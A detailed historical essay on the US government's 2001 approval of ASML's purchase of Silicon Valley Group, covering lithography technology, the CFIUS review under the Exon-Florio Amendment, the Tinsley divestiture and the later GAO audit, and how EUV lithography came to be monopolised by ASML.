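# The US approval of ASML's purchase of Silicon Valley Group in 2001 as a precedent for chip policy

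## The two companies, their machines and the law on foreign takeovers

In May 2001 the Dutch company ASML completed its purchase of Silicon Valley Group (SVG), a Californian maker of equipment for chip factories. SVG was the last major American producer of lithography machines, which use light to print circuit patterns on silicon wafers. A US government committee spent months weighing the national security risk before allowing the sale. ASML later became the only supplier of the machines that print the most advanced chips, including those used to train AI systems. The approval has therefore become a precedent in arguments over whether a country should own critical technology or can rely on allies to hold it.

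### How a lithography machine works

Chipmakers build a chip in layers, and lithography sets the pattern of each layer. They first coat a wafer with photoresist, a polymer that reacts to light. A lithography machine then shines light through a mask, a plate that carries the circuit pattern, and a set of lenses projects a reduced image of the pattern onto the wafer. Developing the photoresist removes it from some areas, so that the next step, such as etching, acts only where the wafer is bare. The cycle then repeats with another mask. Castellano (2001), in *The lithography equipment marketplace*, counted 23 mask layers for a 64-megabit memory chip and estimated that lithography machines made up about a fifth of a chip factory's cost.

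Finer circuits need shorter wavelengths because light spreads as it passes through the tiny openings of a mask. The lens recovers only part of the spread light, which blurs the image, and the blur grows with the wavelength. Engineers put the smallest feature a machine can print as

smallest feature = k₁ × λ / NA

Here λ is the wavelength. NA, the numerical aperture, measures how wide a cone of light the lens can gather. The factor k₁ covers everything else, such as the resist and the design of the mask, and cannot fall below 0.25 in a single exposure. If a factory switches from 248-nanometre to 193-nanometre light and changes nothing else, its smallest features shrink by 22 per cent.

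The industry has moved to shorter wavelengths in steps. *Determinants of Microlithography Industry Leadership* (Chuma and Aoshima, 2003) traces the light source from mercury lamps at 436 and then 365 nanometres to lasers at 248, the usual choice around 2000, and 193, which was just entering production. Manufacturers expected 157 to follow in 2004 or 2005. Lithography at 248, 193 and 157 nanometres is called deep-ultraviolet (DUV) lithography.

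Immersion lithography, a refinement of DUV, puts water between the last lens and the wafer. Water bends light more strongly than air, so the numerical aperture can rise above 1, the limit in air, and the same 193-nanometre laser prints finer patterns. Chipmakers adopted it only after the SVG deal.

Extreme-ultraviolet (EUV) lithography uses light of 13.5 nanometres, a fourteenth of the 193-nanometre wavelength. Air and glass absorb this light, so the machine works in a vacuum and uses mirrors instead of lenses. In 2000 nobody sold an EUV machine. ASML and SVG both belonged to EUV LLC, the Intel-led consortium that was paying US national laboratories to develop the technique. Castellano did not expect chipmakers to need it until about the end of the decade.

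### How American firms lost the market

Two American companies, Perkin-Elmer and GCA, dominated lithography in the 1970s. Perkin-Elmer's machines projected the mask onto the wafer at full size. GCA sold the stepper, which exposes one small patch of the wafer at a time and prints finer detail. In 1980 GCA still had 90 per cent of the world stepper market, according to Chuma and Aoshima. The camera maker Nikon introduced its first stepper that year, and Canon followed. By 1990 Nikon was the largest producer in the world.

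The American share of lithography sales fell from 62 per cent in 1982 to 21 per cent in 1989, according to Pieczulewski's 1995 MIT thesis, *Benchmarking Semiconductor Lithography Equipment Development & Sourcing Practices Among Leading-Edge U.S. Manufacturers*. US companies' sales slipped only from $240 million to $215 million, but the world market nearly tripled.

Much of that growth came from Japanese memory-chip makers, who had grown tired of GCA. A former GCA executive quoted by Pieczulewski recalled that by 1980 Japanese customers found the company's stepper slow, unreliable and hard to operate. GCA knew this but thought a machine good enough for American factories should be good enough for Japanese ones. Pieczulewski thinks the Japanese state was less responsible than politicians in Washington tended to claim. From 1976 the state sponsored a joint research project of five electronics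 companies, but Nikon and Canon were never members. The project gave them contracts for prototypes, and Canon's payment covered only a fifth to a quarter of the cost of developing its machine. The contracts were more useful to Nikon and Canon as a guide to what five very large customers wanted to buy.

This decline brought SVG into lithography. It had made other wafer-processing equipment until the 1990s, when it took over Micrascan, a machine that Perkin-Elmer had developed with IBM. Micrascan was an early scanner, which sweeps the mask and wafer past a narrow slit of light so that it uses only the best part of the lens. In an article on the industry site SemiWiki that draws on oral-history interviews, SVG's chief executive, Papken Der Torossian, recalls that the machine broke down more than once an hour and took two and a half years and tens of millions of dollars to fix. He also recalls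 that in 1992 the Dutch electronics group Philips offered him ASML, which it then owned, for $60 million. He did not have the money and proposed an exchange of shares, but Philips wanted cash. This account of the offer rests on his memory, but it fits what Chuma and Aoshima report about ASML's weak business in the recession of 1991 and 1992 and Philips's efforts to reduce its risk.

ASML recovered quickly. In the table, the figures for 1982 and 1989 come from Pieczulewski and those for 2000 from Chuma and Aoshima. The two sources may not define the market in the same way, so small differences between the years mean little.

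| Supplier | 1982 | 1989 | 2000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nikon | 13.5% | 37.9% | 36% |
| Canon | 15.8% | 24.1% | 21% |
| ASML | (founded 1984) | 8.8% | 30% |
| Perkin-Elmer's business, later SVG's | 32.6% | 5.8% | about 7% |
| GCA | 10.4% | 9.3% | (left the market) |

The 7 per cent for SVG is inferred from Chuma and Aoshima's figures of 30 per cent for ASML alone and 37 per cent with SVG. Castellano's counts of machines sold in 1999 are broadly consistent with this, at 270 for Nikon, 195 for ASML and 50 for SVG. But all of SVG's were DUV machines, a more advanced class in which ASML and SVG together outsold Nikon by 187 to 150.

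### The deal of October 2000

The two companies had talked on and off about combining since 1994. ASML broke off one round of talks in October 1999 because a sudden upturn in chip demand kept its managers fully occupied with raising output. Its chief executive, Doug Dunn, reopened the talks in July 2000, and the companies announced a merger agreement on 2 October.

ASML paid entirely in its own stock. According to ASML's *ASM Lithography Holding NV to acquire Silicon Valley Group Inc* (2000), the deal was worth about $1.6 billion, and SVG's shareholders would receive 1.286 ASML shares for each SVG share, a premium of 58 per cent over the market price. They would own roughly a tenth of the combined company. The Dutch trade magazine Computable reported that investors in Amsterdam thought the price too high, and ASML's shares fell 5.1 per cent on the news.

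Later accounts often value the purchase at about $1.2 billion, most likely based on ASML's share price near completion. Silicon Valley Group's *Preliminary Proxy Statement*, from December 2000, warned shareholders that the exchange ratio was fixed and that the ASML stock offered for each SVG share had already fallen in value from $41.55 to $28.05 since the end of September. SVG's 34.8 million ordinary shares would convert into about 44.8 million ASML shares. On those shares alone, a total of $1.2 billion corresponds to an ASML price of around $27, between the $32 of September and the $22 of late December. *ASM Gets OK on Silicon Valley Buy*, a news item from May 2001, still described a $1.6 billion buyout.

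In public, ASML stressed the size and research capacity it would gain by buying Silicon Valley Group (SVG). The merger would make it the world's largest lithography supplier and give it a bigger budget for the next generation of machines. SVG's optical skills would also complement those of Carl Zeiss, ASML's German lens supplier. ASML also said there was "little overlap" between the two businesses, an allusion to Intel, then the world's largest chipmaker, which accounted for about 56 per cent of SVG's fiscal 1999 sales. The list of ASML's major customers in the same document includes Intel's smaller rival AMD but not Intel.

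Those customer figures and analysts' comments at the time are strong evidence that ASML bought SVG mainly to win Intel as a customer, although ASML's announcement did not name Intel. Dan Hutcheson of the market research firm VLSI Research told Computable that Intel alone bought a fifth of all steppers and scanners. In 1999 Intel had put $15 million into SVG's work on 157-nanometre lithography, which raised its stake in SVG to 4.7 per cent, and had ordered $100 million worth of 193-nanometre machines. Intel also built its factories as exact copies of one another, so a supplier to one could expect orders from the rest. ASML also gained Toshiba, an SVG customer in Japan, where ASML had hardly sold anything.

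SVG's board favored the sale because it worried about the company's dependence on a few customers and the rising cost of research, and because SVG's bankers had found no other serious buyer.

### The law on foreign takeovers

The Department of Justice cleared the merger under competition law on 3 November 2000, before the 30-day waiting period ended. The merger still faced review under the Exon-Florio Amendment, a 1988 law that grew out of the same alarm about Japan that had followed GCA's decline.

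In 1986 the Japanese company Fujitsu tried to buy 80 per cent of Fairchild, a large Californian chipmaker. Opponents said that the sale would give Japan vital technology and leave the United States dependent on Japanese chips. The Reagan administration had few ways to stop it, according to the Institute for International Economics' *The Exon-Florio Amendment* (2006). The Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States (CFIUS), a group of federal agencies chaired by the Treasury, could only study a takeover and advise the president. The president would have had to declare a national emergency under a sanctions law to block one, which one senator called "virtually the equivalent of a declaration of hostilities" against the buyer's government. Fujitsu dropped its bid anyway and blamed the political controversy.

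Senator James Exon of Nebraska then proposed to let the president block takeovers that threatened "the national security or essential commerce of the United States". His bill would have had officials consider unemployment, lost skills and the economic welfare of particular industries. The administration strongly opposed this. Commerce Secretary Malcolm Baldrige said such language would alarm any foreign investor, and Treasury Secretary James Baker hinted at a veto. Exon's allies answered that the power was discretionary and that other countries routinely screened investment on economic grounds. A Senate committee tried a compromise, "essential commerce which affects national security", but President Reagan threatened to veto the entire trade act if it stayed in, and Congress removed it. The bill had already stopped covering joint ventures and licensing agreements, so a foreign company could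 still license American technology without coming under the new law.

The version that passed lets the president block a foreign takeover on two conditions. There must be credible evidence that the foreign owner might act in a way that threatens to impair national security, and other laws must be inadequate to deal with the threat. In practice CFIUS does most of the work:

1. The companies file a notice. Filing is voluntary, but a member agency can open a review on its own at any time, even after a sale has closed, which gives buyers good reason to file first.
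2. CFIUS has 30 days for an initial review. Most cases that raise a concern turn on whether the buyer will accept conditions that remove it, known as a mitigation agreement.
3. If doubts remain, CFIUS carries out an investigation of up to 45 days and reports to the president.
4. The president has 15 days to decide.

The companies can also withdraw their notice and file again, which restarts the clock.

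The law does not define national security, and the Treasury's regulations leave it open on purpose so as not to tie the president's hands. It does list factors for the president to consider. Congress wrote the first three into the original law and added the other two in 1992:

- the domestic production that national defence is likely to require;
- the capacity of domestic industries to meet defence needs, including their workers, technology and materials;
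- foreign control of domestic industries, as it affects that capacity;
- the effect on sales of military goods or technology to countries that support terrorism or spread missiles or chemical and biological weapons;
- the effect on US technological leadership in areas affecting national security.

All five factors were in force when ASML and SVG filed their notice in December 2000. The committee rarely opposed a sale, and by 1991 it had recommended blocking one of more than 500 takeovers. Congress had considered protecting important industries for their own sake but decided against it, so opponents of the SVG deal had to connect the loss of the country's last big lithography company to defence. They could try to do so under the factor on technological leadership, since the military depends on advanced chips. They could also point to SVG's subsidiary Tinsley Laboratories, which polished optics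 for spy satellites.

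## How the review went, and what the government asked for

ASML and SVG filed their notice with CFIUS on 13 December 2000, five weeks before George W. Bush succeeded Bill Clinton as president. They hoped to complete the merger early in 2001, but CFIUS did not let it proceed until 3 May. The only condition that became public concerned Tinsley, which brought in about 2 per cent of SVG's revenue.

### The objections

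The fullest public case against the sale appeared in the Washington Post on 7 January. In *What We Fail to Grasp*, Alan Tonelson (2001), a research fellow at a business-affiliated think tank, began with Tinsley, the only maker of many of the mirrors and lenses in US spy satellite cameras. Those satellites had supplied much of the American intelligence in the Gulf War, and Tinsley's optics were also used in missile-defence lasers. Tonelson accepted that the Netherlands was a loyal NATO ally. He worried more about ASML's partners and customers. Its lens supplier, Zeiss, had offices in Libya and Syria, and the Taiwanese chipmakers ASML worked with were moving increasingly advanced production to China.

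Tonelson also objected to losing the lithography business itself. By his figures, the government had spent more than $1 billion since 1987 to keep a world-class lithography industry under American ownership, and SVG and Tinsley had received tens of millions of dollars in public funds. SVG had used special testing equipment from Livermore, one of the national laboratories that design nuclear weapons, and had access to the laboratories' EUV research. In 1996 the Clinton administration had helped SVG avoid a takeover by Canon. Tonelson asked whether private owners should be free to sell foreign buyers what taxpayers had helped build.

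The public money was a good political argument but a weak legal one, because the factors in the Exon-Florio Amendment do not include who paid for a technology. Tonelson's point about export controls fitted the law better. He wrote that American-owned companies have to obey US export law, but ASML would have to do so only for its activities in the United States. If it moved SVG's plants overseas, or attributed a new product to research at Zeiss, he argued, American rules would become "practically irrelevant". Opponents needed to show a gap of this kind in other laws before the president could act.

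In the week before the article, Senator Robert Bennett, a Utah Republican, had asked Treasury Secretary Lawrence Summers to authorize a full investigation. Tonelson supported the request partly because of its timing. Without an investigation, the government's power to hold up the sale would expire on Friday 12 January, eight days before Bush took office. An investigation would add 45 days and leave the decision to the new administration. According to Tonelson, some career officials were complaining privately that their superiors had paid too little attention to the security question.

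After Bush took office, three members of the Senate Armed Services Committee urged him to block the sale. Aviation Week's *Senators oppose foreign purchase of satellite parts maker* links their objection to Tinsley's "unique capabilities". Chris Miller's *Chip War* (2022), a history of the chip industry, reports that senators raised EUV technology in a letter to Bush. The two accounts probably describe the same letter, but Aviation Week's summary does not mention EUV, so it is hard to say how much the senators cared about lithography compared with satellites.

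Accounts also differ on how broad the Pentagon's concerns were. ASML (2004) recalled in a company history that the Defense Department and several legislators had concerns about selling a high-tech American company to a foreign one. In the trade press, *ASML sells Tinsley to SSG Precision Optronics* (Bruns, 2001) attributed the long review specifically to worries about Tinsley's lens-making and mirror-polishing technology.

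### The reply from ASML and its customers

ASML treated the problem as small. In a press release of 6 February, ASML (2001) said that the government's inquiries focused on Tinsley, which did "a limited amount of US defense-related work". ASML had an obvious interest in saying so, but the eventual terms suggest that it was right about the government's focus.

When the review ended, ASML's chief executive, Doug Dunn, argued in *ASM Lithography and Silicon Valley Group receive CFIUS approval* (2001) that the merger would provide more jobs in both the United States and Europe and preserve "strong technology development" in the United States. ASML already earned about 28 per cent of its revenue there, and around half of the combined company's 7,500 employees would work there. Dunn's promise of further American investment partly answered the fear that SVG's plants would move abroad, but the published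 terms of the approval did not require ASML to keep it.

Dunn thanked both companies' customers and the Semiconductor Industry Association, the trade group of American chipmakers, for their support during the review. He said that they "understand and fully support this commercial transaction". Chipmakers had reason to support the merger because it promised them a lithography supplier with more money for research. Intel, SVG's largest customer, also stood to receive about 1.4 million ASML shares in exchange for its stake in SVG. The chipmakers' support is good evidence that the American industry did not fear depending on ASML, but weaker evidence about national security, which was not their responsibility.

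### From the first filing to the agreement

The companies withdrew their notice on Friday 5 January, a week before the first 30-day review was due to end, and announced this the following Monday. Tonelson's article calling for a delay came out on the Sunday in between, when the delay had in effect already begun. ASML said in *ASM Lithography, Silicon Valley Group announce intent to withdraw* (2001) that the move was meant to give officials more time.

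Withdrawal was also how CFIUS preferred to handle difficult cases. *Defense Trade* (2002), an audit of CFIUS by Congress's General Accounting Office, reports that the committee tried to avoid both investigations and presidential decisions, because an investigation could make other foreign investors nervous and a presidential decision could be politically sensitive. Between 1997 and 2001 CFIUS let the companies in 13 acquisitions withdraw and file again.

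ASML and SVG refiled on 5 February, after Bush had taken office. Two days later SVG's shareholders approved the merger with about 99.4 per cent of the votes cast, according to ASML's *Silicon Valley Group, Inc. stockholders approve merger with ASM Lithography Holding NV* (2001). But the second 30-day review ended without a settlement, and on 7 March the companies confirmed that CFIUS would carry out a 45-day investigation. Dunn said in ASML's *ASM Lithography, Silicon Valley Group confirm CFIUS to conduct 45-day review* (2001) that the companies were "disappointed by this brief delay".

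Few takeovers reached this stage. CFIUS investigated only four of the 320 acquisitions that companies notified it of between 1997 and 2001, according to GAO. It finished with 306 of them within 30 days.

Erik Loopstra, an engineer on ASML's EUV project, recalled in the company history that his team knew it would have to reconcile its work with Silicon Valley Group's and was "temporarily paralyzed" while the government held up the merger. Meanwhile, the chip industry was entering a severe slump. Under the terms described in SVG's *Proxy Statement*, either company could abandon the merger if it had not closed by 30 June.

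On 24 April the companies announced that the 45 days had expired and that CFIUS would have to send a recommendation to Bush. ASML's *Presidential review required for approval of the merger* (2001) does not mention what the committee meant to recommend. On 3 May the companies announced an agreement with CFIUS, and they completed the merger on 21 May. Bruns says the CFIUS process took seven months, apparently counting from the announcement of the merger in October. The agreement came a little under five months after the first filing.

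### The condition on Tinsley

The agreement gave ASML six months to explore what to do with Tinsley, including "a good-faith effort to sell" it. If ASML did not sell, it could keep Tinsley but would have to run it under restrictions set by CFIUS. Tinsley had revenue of about $17 million in fiscal 2000, out of SVG's total of $842 million.

According to ASML's 2004 history, the company agreed to sell Tinsley to an American buyer within a set time. That is a firmer commitment than the one ASML announced in May 2001, which was to make an effort to sell. The announcement is better evidence because ASML made it at the time and investors were relying on it. The difference matters because a company that promises only an effort can fail to sell and still keep its word.

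On 18 December 2001 ASML sold Tinsley to SSG Precision Optronics, a Massachusetts company that made optical systems for satellites and other demanding uses. ASML (2001) announced that it would keep Tinsley's work on chipmaking equipment, which became a unit called ASML Optics. Dunn said that ASML had bought SVG partly to expand its "access to lithography competence", and that it had promised to try to sell Tinsley in order to satisfy CFIUS about the ownership of defence and space optics.

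The published terms therefore addressed Tonelson's worry about satellites but let ASML keep SVG's lithography business. They did not limit what ASML could do with SVG's scanners or EUV research, or require ASML to keep any factory or laboratory in the United States.

One possible explanation is that officials thought export controls were enough for lithography, which would mean that they considered and rejected Tonelson's argument about overseas production. In its comments on the audit, the Treasury named export controls among the laws that officials should rely on before turning to the Exon-Florio Amendment. Another possible explanation is that officials did not see commercial chipmaking machines as a security matter. The published evidence does not show which explanation is right.

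### The audit of 2002

In September 2002 GAO criticized a CFIUS agreement for being too vague to enforce. GAO didn't name the companies, but the agreement is almost certainly ASML's. GAO found only two agreements in 1997–2001 that rested on the Exon-Florio Amendment. The Justice Department negotiated one, which involved a communications company. The Defense Department negotiated the other, which required a "good faith effort" to sell a subsidiary. The foreign buyer sold only part of that subsidiary. ASML's press releases describe the same promise and a similar partial sale.

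If the match is right, the audit reveals several terms that ASML did not announce:

- If ASML could not sell Tinsley, it had to move a certain portion of the business into a new entity under an independent governance board.
- It also had to keep Tinsley able to carry out government contracts, for example by maintaining a certain level of investment in equipment and staff.
- ASML probably had to appoint a board member, whom the Treasury and Defense secretaries would approve, to oversee the agreement and report on it twice a year. GAO attributes this term to one of the two agreements without specifying which, but the Defense Department's role points to ASML's.

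None of these terms concerns lithography, which makes a secret lithography condition less likely. However, GAO did not reproduce the agreement, so the full text could still include one.

The audit also contains details of the sale that ASML and SSG kept private. At least one other company had offered to buy the whole subsidiary. The foreign owner instead sold part of it in exchange for stock in the acquiring company, and said it had kept the rest for lack of interested buyers. The agreement did not define a "good faith effort" or a "reasonable" offer, so officials had no standard for judging whether the company had kept its promise. GAO warned that they might have to go to court to settle such questions. The company also maintained that the requirement to support government contracts did not apply to the part it had kept.

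The company that had to appoint a board member also missed one of its deadlines, and the agreement set no penalty for this. GAO did not identify the deadline, but it may have been the six-month deadline for selling Tinsley. Even counted from the merger's closing, the six months ended on 21 November, four weeks before the sale to SSG.

GAO objected that nobody could tell whether selling part of Tinsley protected national security as well as selling all of it, though it did not find that any sensitive technology had leaked. The worry was reasonable because satellites and lithography machines both need extremely precise optics, which is why SVG had wanted Tinsley. ASML may therefore have kept some of the know-how that had concerned the Pentagon, even though the defence contracts went to SSG.

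The Defense Department replied that it was satisfied with the companies' commitments. Lisa Bronson, the deputy under secretary responsible for technology security, wrote that more specific terms would draw the government into companies' business decisions, "which should be avoided". She also did not want CFIUS to become a way to impose performance requirements on foreign buyers. GAO answered that a law for blocking takeovers inherently involves the government in business decisions. It pointed out that American competition authorities already went much further when they made a company sell a subsidiary. Some of their settlements let the government approve the buyer and appoint a trustee to complete the sale if the company missed its deadline.

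The Defense Department was satisfied, and its view deserves some weight because it was better placed than GAO to judge what the satellite programs needed. But the department gave GAO no documents showing that it had checked on the companies beyond some initial meetings, and its officials had indicated that monitoring was not their job. The Treasury agreed only to name the responsible agency in future agreements.

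### Whether Bush made a decision

Bush probably never ruled on the merger personally, although the announcement of 24 April implied that he would have to. GAO describes an unnamed case in which the companies withdrew once, filed again, failed to reach agreement within the second 30 days and went through an investigation. They agreed on conditions after the investigation ended but before the president decided. CFIUS then let them withdraw again and file a new case so that the president would not need to decide.

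Every step of this matches ASML's dates. GAO's yearly figures also fit, since they show one investigation in 2001, which ended in a withdrawal without a presidential decision. The only presidential decision in the five-year period came in another case, in which the companies and CFIUS reached agreement by the end of the investigation. CFIUS would have had to clear a third filing between 3 and 21 May, which was feasible because it sometimes cleared a refiled notice in five days.

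Bush's administration allowed the sale, most likely without a formal decision by Bush. Since 1992 the law had required the president to report to Congress on every takeover case he decided, including those he allowed. By withdrawing the case before Bush ruled, the companies and CFIUS avoided a report that might have explained why the government asked for so little on lithography.

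## What the purchase gave ASML: Chris Miller's account and the record

Chris Miller's *Chip War* gives the best-known explanation of why the government asked for so little on lithography. Miller, a historian at Tufts University, covers the sale of SVG in a chapter called "Lithography Wars". He treats it as a late stage in the transfer of EUV research from American laboratories to a Dutch company.

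### Miller's account

In the 1990s Intel was funding EUV research but did not make lithography machines, so it needed a company that could turn the research into a product. Nikon and Canon led the market, but after a decade of trade disputes with Japan, Washington did not want to share American research with them. It had no such dispute with the Netherlands, where ASML is based. In Odd Lots' *ASML, the Obscure Powerhouse at the Cutting Edge of Chip Technology*, a 2021 podcast interview, Miller said that no American lithography company looked like a credible candidate, which left Nikon or ASML, and that people saw ASML as "the least risky option".

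Some members of Congress and Pentagon officials objected when ASML bought SVG. *Historic battle over lithography*, Hossain's abridged retelling of Miller's chapter, says most officials dismissed their worry as Cold War paranoia. Intel's chief executive, Craig Barrett, argued that new machines would reach the United States later without the merger. The Bush administration wanted to protect only technologies vital to the military and did not count EUV among them.

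Miller attributes the decision to a widespread belief in Washington that globalization was good for the United States. He thinks the critics were right that ASML would end up with the EUV technology from American laboratories. He concludes in his book that EUV manufacturing "wasn't globalized, it was monopolized" (quoted among the extracts in Principus' *Chip War*).

The sale, the objections and Intel's support are facts, while the role of globalization is Miller's judgement about motives. Good evidence from the time supports that judgement. The day before ASML and SVG filed their notice, Markoff (2000) wrote in the New York Times article *Rivals Cooperate on Chip Equipment* that the old fear of foreign ownership had "all but vanished". Intel's co-founder Gordon Moore told him that people in the industry were "riding high" and not very concerned.

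But Markoff also reported a more practical reason than belief in globalization for working with foreign companies. The next generation of machines would cost almost $1 billion to develop, and the US government was paying for less and less of the research. The Pentagon's research agency, DARPA, had cut its spending on chipmaking technology from more than $300 million a year in the early 1990s to $55 million.

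In a review of *Chip War*, the economist Kenneth Flamm (2024) complains that Miller neglects rising costs and how they reduced the number of companies in the industry. He also finds Miller inconsistent on export controls, which the book treats as overrated against the Soviet Union but potentially devastating against China. A newsletter review, The Chip Letter's *Chip War*, suggests that some of the book's problems are about economics as much as geopolitics, and describes Miller as "quite relaxed" about ASML being Dutch. Flamm does not discuss the SVG sale, but his criticism about costs applies to it, because officials who cared nothing for globalization might still have approved the sale if they thought no American company could afford EUV.

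### How EUV research reached ASML

The science behind extreme ultraviolet lithography came from both Japan and the United States. VerWey (2024), in *Tracing the Emergence of Extreme Ultraviolet Lithography*, attributes it partly to Hiroo Kinoshita of the Japanese telephone company NTT, who began considering the idea in 1984 and presented his first results two years later to a sceptical audience. Researchers at Livermore took up his work and proposed a complete system in 1988. In the early 1990s, Kinoshita and his colleagues developed a two-mirror system with Tinsley, which SVG later owned.

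Intel approved $200 million for EUV in 1992. Two years later the Energy Department began funding a national program at its laboratories, and SVG was among the companies that worked on the mirrors. When budget cuts ended the program, Intel paid to keep the researchers together and in 1997 led the formation of EUV LLC, a consortium that committed $250 million and covered all of the laboratories' EUV costs. At the time the Commerce Department hoped that a new generation of lithography would let the United States "regain leadership in international markets".

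Accounts differ on who owned the results. VerWey reports that the consortium obtained the rights to everything it paid for, while the Energy Department kept a free licence for defence uses. This is more convincing than the account in Calcalist, an Israeli business newspaper, that the US government owned the results and licensed them out, because VerWey draws on the consortium's launch announcement and a history co-written by its former head. Either way, the government could control who received the results, because its contract with the consortium included a "net U.S. benefit" clause that required members to use the technology in support of American manufacturing.

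That clause made it difficult to bring in a foreign company. But according to Works in Progress' *The world's most complex machine* (2026), SVG was the only established lithography company in the consortium at the start, and the other members thought it too small to rely on. Intel pushed for ASML to join, and in 1999 the government agreed, although some officials objected that technology developed with taxpayers' money might go abroad. In return, according to VerWey, ASML promised to build an American factory comparable to its Dutch one, buy 55 per cent of the components for its EUV machines from American suppliers, and share what it learned from its European research.

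Nobody enforced the promise on components, according to Works in Progress. About 80 per cent of ASML's spending on suppliers now goes to companies in Europe and the Middle East.

The third promise had value because ASML was already doing its own research. It had started a European EUV program with Zeiss and Oxford Instruments in 1998, and by 2000 Zeiss and a German institute were making progress on the reflective coatings that EUV mirrors need.

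The US government would not allow Nikon and Canon to receive a licence. As VerWey shows, both companies still joined a government-backed Japanese EUV program in 2002 and promised machines to customers for years afterwards. Canon gave up by 2009 and Nikon in 2011. The account in the extracts from *Chip War*, in which the exclusion led both companies to decide against building EUV machines, is therefore too simple. The exclusion probably did hurt them, and the consortium's former head later wrote that it had prevented "a robust competitive environment" for EUV.

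### What the approval itself transferred

ASML therefore had access to the American research two years before it bought SVG. Markoff's list of the companies funding the consortium's work in December 2000 includes ASML but not SVG.

The purchase gave ASML SVG's engineers, its experience with EUV mirrors, its rights to the consortium's technology and part of Tinsley's polishing business. The published histories do not compare the two companies' licences, so SVG may have held some rights that ASML lacked. But ASML had already joined the consortium on terms that let it build commercial EUV machines, so any extra rights are unlikely to have mattered much.

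The larger effect was on competition. SVG was the only American company in a position to build and sell an EUV machine, so when the government approved the purchase in 2001, it left no American-owned company that could. The government had already made its most important decision about the technology itself in 1999, when it let ASML into the consortium.

The agreement on Tinsley may also have left lithography alone because officials thought they had already settled the terms for EUV in 1999. No published document confirms this, but the 2001 agreement has no terms like the 1999 promises on factories and suppliers.

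### How strong SVG was

Tonelson called SVG healthy, and its accounts for fiscal 2000 supported that view. Sales rose 78 per cent to $842.3 million, and the company earned $46.8 million. Miller, however, describes SVG as well behind its rivals.

Market share supports Miller's account. In 2000 SVG sold only about a quarter as much lithography equipment as ASML. SVG's total sales also included other wafer-processing equipment. Fiscal 2000 was a boom year, and worldwide chip sales fell by 32 per cent in 2001.

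SVG's technology was better than its market share suggests. By Castellano's counts, SVG made about one in seven of the DUV machines sold by SVG, Nikon and ASML in 1999. Intel's large order for SVG's 193-nanometre machines is also good evidence that they were competitive. Markoff described SVG as the company likely to bring EUV to market, which is hard to reconcile with Miller's remark that no American company was credible. But Markoff was writing after SVG had agreed to join ASML, so he may have assumed that SVG would have ASML's money.

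SVG's real weakness was money. Works in Progress reports that it ran into cash-flow difficulties before the sale. Even a profitable manufacturer can run short of cash when it grows quickly, because it has to pay for parts long before its customers pay for machines. At its fiscal 2000 earnings, SVG would have needed 21 years to earn the $1 billion that Markoff reported for the next generation of machines. The consortium was paying for some of that, but SVG would still have had to develop a commercial product, and it depended on Intel for more than half of its sales.

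SVG's other big project, the 157-nanometre lithography that Intel had invested in, also turned out badly. Lenses for that wavelength needed calcium fluoride, a brittle crystal that is expensive to polish. Nikon spent years on the same approach and abandoned it in 2005.

### What ASML did with SVG

ASML kept SVG's lithography plant in Wilton, Connecticut, which SVG had acquired from Perkin-Elmer. The plant still makes parts for ASML's DUV and EUV machines. Owning it probably also helped ASML answer questions about the American factory it had promised in 1999.

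ASML had less use for the rest of SVG. In December 2002, during the industry's slump, it announced that it would close SVG's track business, which made machines for coating wafers with photoresist and developing them. It also put up for sale the thermal business, which made furnaces for wafers, and found a buyer in 2003. It discontinued SVG's Micrascan line and built its later machines on its own TWINSCAN design, which measures one wafer while it exposes another.

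ASML thus gave up much of what SVG had sold. It kept a factory, experienced engineers and a better chance of selling to Intel, which fits the evidence that Intel was the main reason for the purchase.

### What EUV still needed

In 2001 ASML had only a small team working on an EUV prototype. VerWey recounts that a keynote speaker at a lithography conference in 2005 predicted, "No one will ever print a wafer for profit with EUV". ASML shipped the first two prototypes in 2006 to research centers in Belgium and New York State, but they were far too slow and unreliable for a factory.

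The hardest problem was making enough light. Cymer, a San Diego company, developed a source that drops tiny balls of molten tin through a vacuum. A laser hits each ball twice, first to flatten it and then to turn it into a plasma that gives off EUV light. The process repeats 50,000 times a second. In 2005 Cymer asked the German company Trumpf for a powerful enough laser, which took about ten years to develop, according to the extracts from *Chip War* in Energy Skeptic's *Book review of "Chip War" and the Fragility of microchips*. Zeiss had to make mirrors so smooth that, if one were as large as Germany, its biggest bump would be a tenth of a millimetre high.

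ASML could wait because it was winning the market for DUV machines. It adopted immersion lithography on the advice of Burn Lin, a researcher at the Taiwanese chipmaker TSMC, while Nikon was still working on machines that used 157-nanometre light. By 2010 ASML had two thirds of the lithography market. It still ran short of money, and in 2012 it sold 23 per cent of its shares to Intel, Samsung and TSMC. Intel committed $4 billion in shares and research funding, and the other two about $1 billion each. ASML also agreed to buy Cymer for $2.5 billion.

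Works in Progress cites an estimate that the industry had spent more than $20 billion on EUV by 2014. Miller told the podcast Decoder that until 2015 it was very uncertain whether the technology would ever work. The first products with EUV-made chips went on sale in 2019, 18 years after the SVG deal. ASML delivered 48 EUV machines in 2025, according to the technology newsletter Winston, and it remains the only company that makes them.

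Officials in 2001 could have foreseen that American chipmakers would depend on foreign lithography companies, and Tonelson told them so. A monopoly would have been very hard to predict, because Nikon and Canon were still competing with ASML and few people were sure that EUV would work.

### If the government had blocked the sale

If the United States had blocked the sale, ASML would still have had access to EUV through its place in the consortium, its own research and its partnership with Zeiss. At best, the United States would have kept an American competitor to ASML, and that would have depended on who paid for that competitor.

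If SVG had stayed independent, it would have had to survive the 2001 slump, recover from the failure of 157-nanometre lithography and then develop EUV for more than a decade. Intel was the only likely source of money, and there is some evidence that it would have helped. Intel evidently wanted more than one supplier and was willing to pay for it. In 2003 it bought $90 million of Nikon's bonds, partly to keep Nikon committed to EUV, and put $20 million into Cymer.

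That might have kept SVG alive for several years. But even ASML, which had most of the market, needed billions from three chipmakers in 2012. SVG would have had to raise similar sums with far lower sales, and Samsung and TSMC would have had little reason to invest in a company that mostly served Intel.

SVG's bankers had found no serious buyer, American or foreign, apart from ASML. Applied Materials, the largest American maker of chip equipment, was an obvious candidate, but it had entered lithography through a joint venture with ASML, which ASML dissolved in early 2001. Intel could have afforded SVG, but its competitors might have been reluctant to buy their most important machines from a company Intel owned.

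Markoff recalled an earlier rescue, around 1990, when Nikon tried to buy Perkin-Elmer's lithography business and IBM intervened to keep it in American hands. That saved the business but hardly raised its market share over the next decade. A second rescue would have needed a buyer prepared to invest far more.

Government support for SVG was the option with the best chance of raising enough money, but Washington would have had to reverse its policy and keep the new one through several administrations. Earlier public support had not saved GCA, which closed in 1993 after a great deal of help from Sematech, a research consortium that chipmakers and the Pentagon funded.

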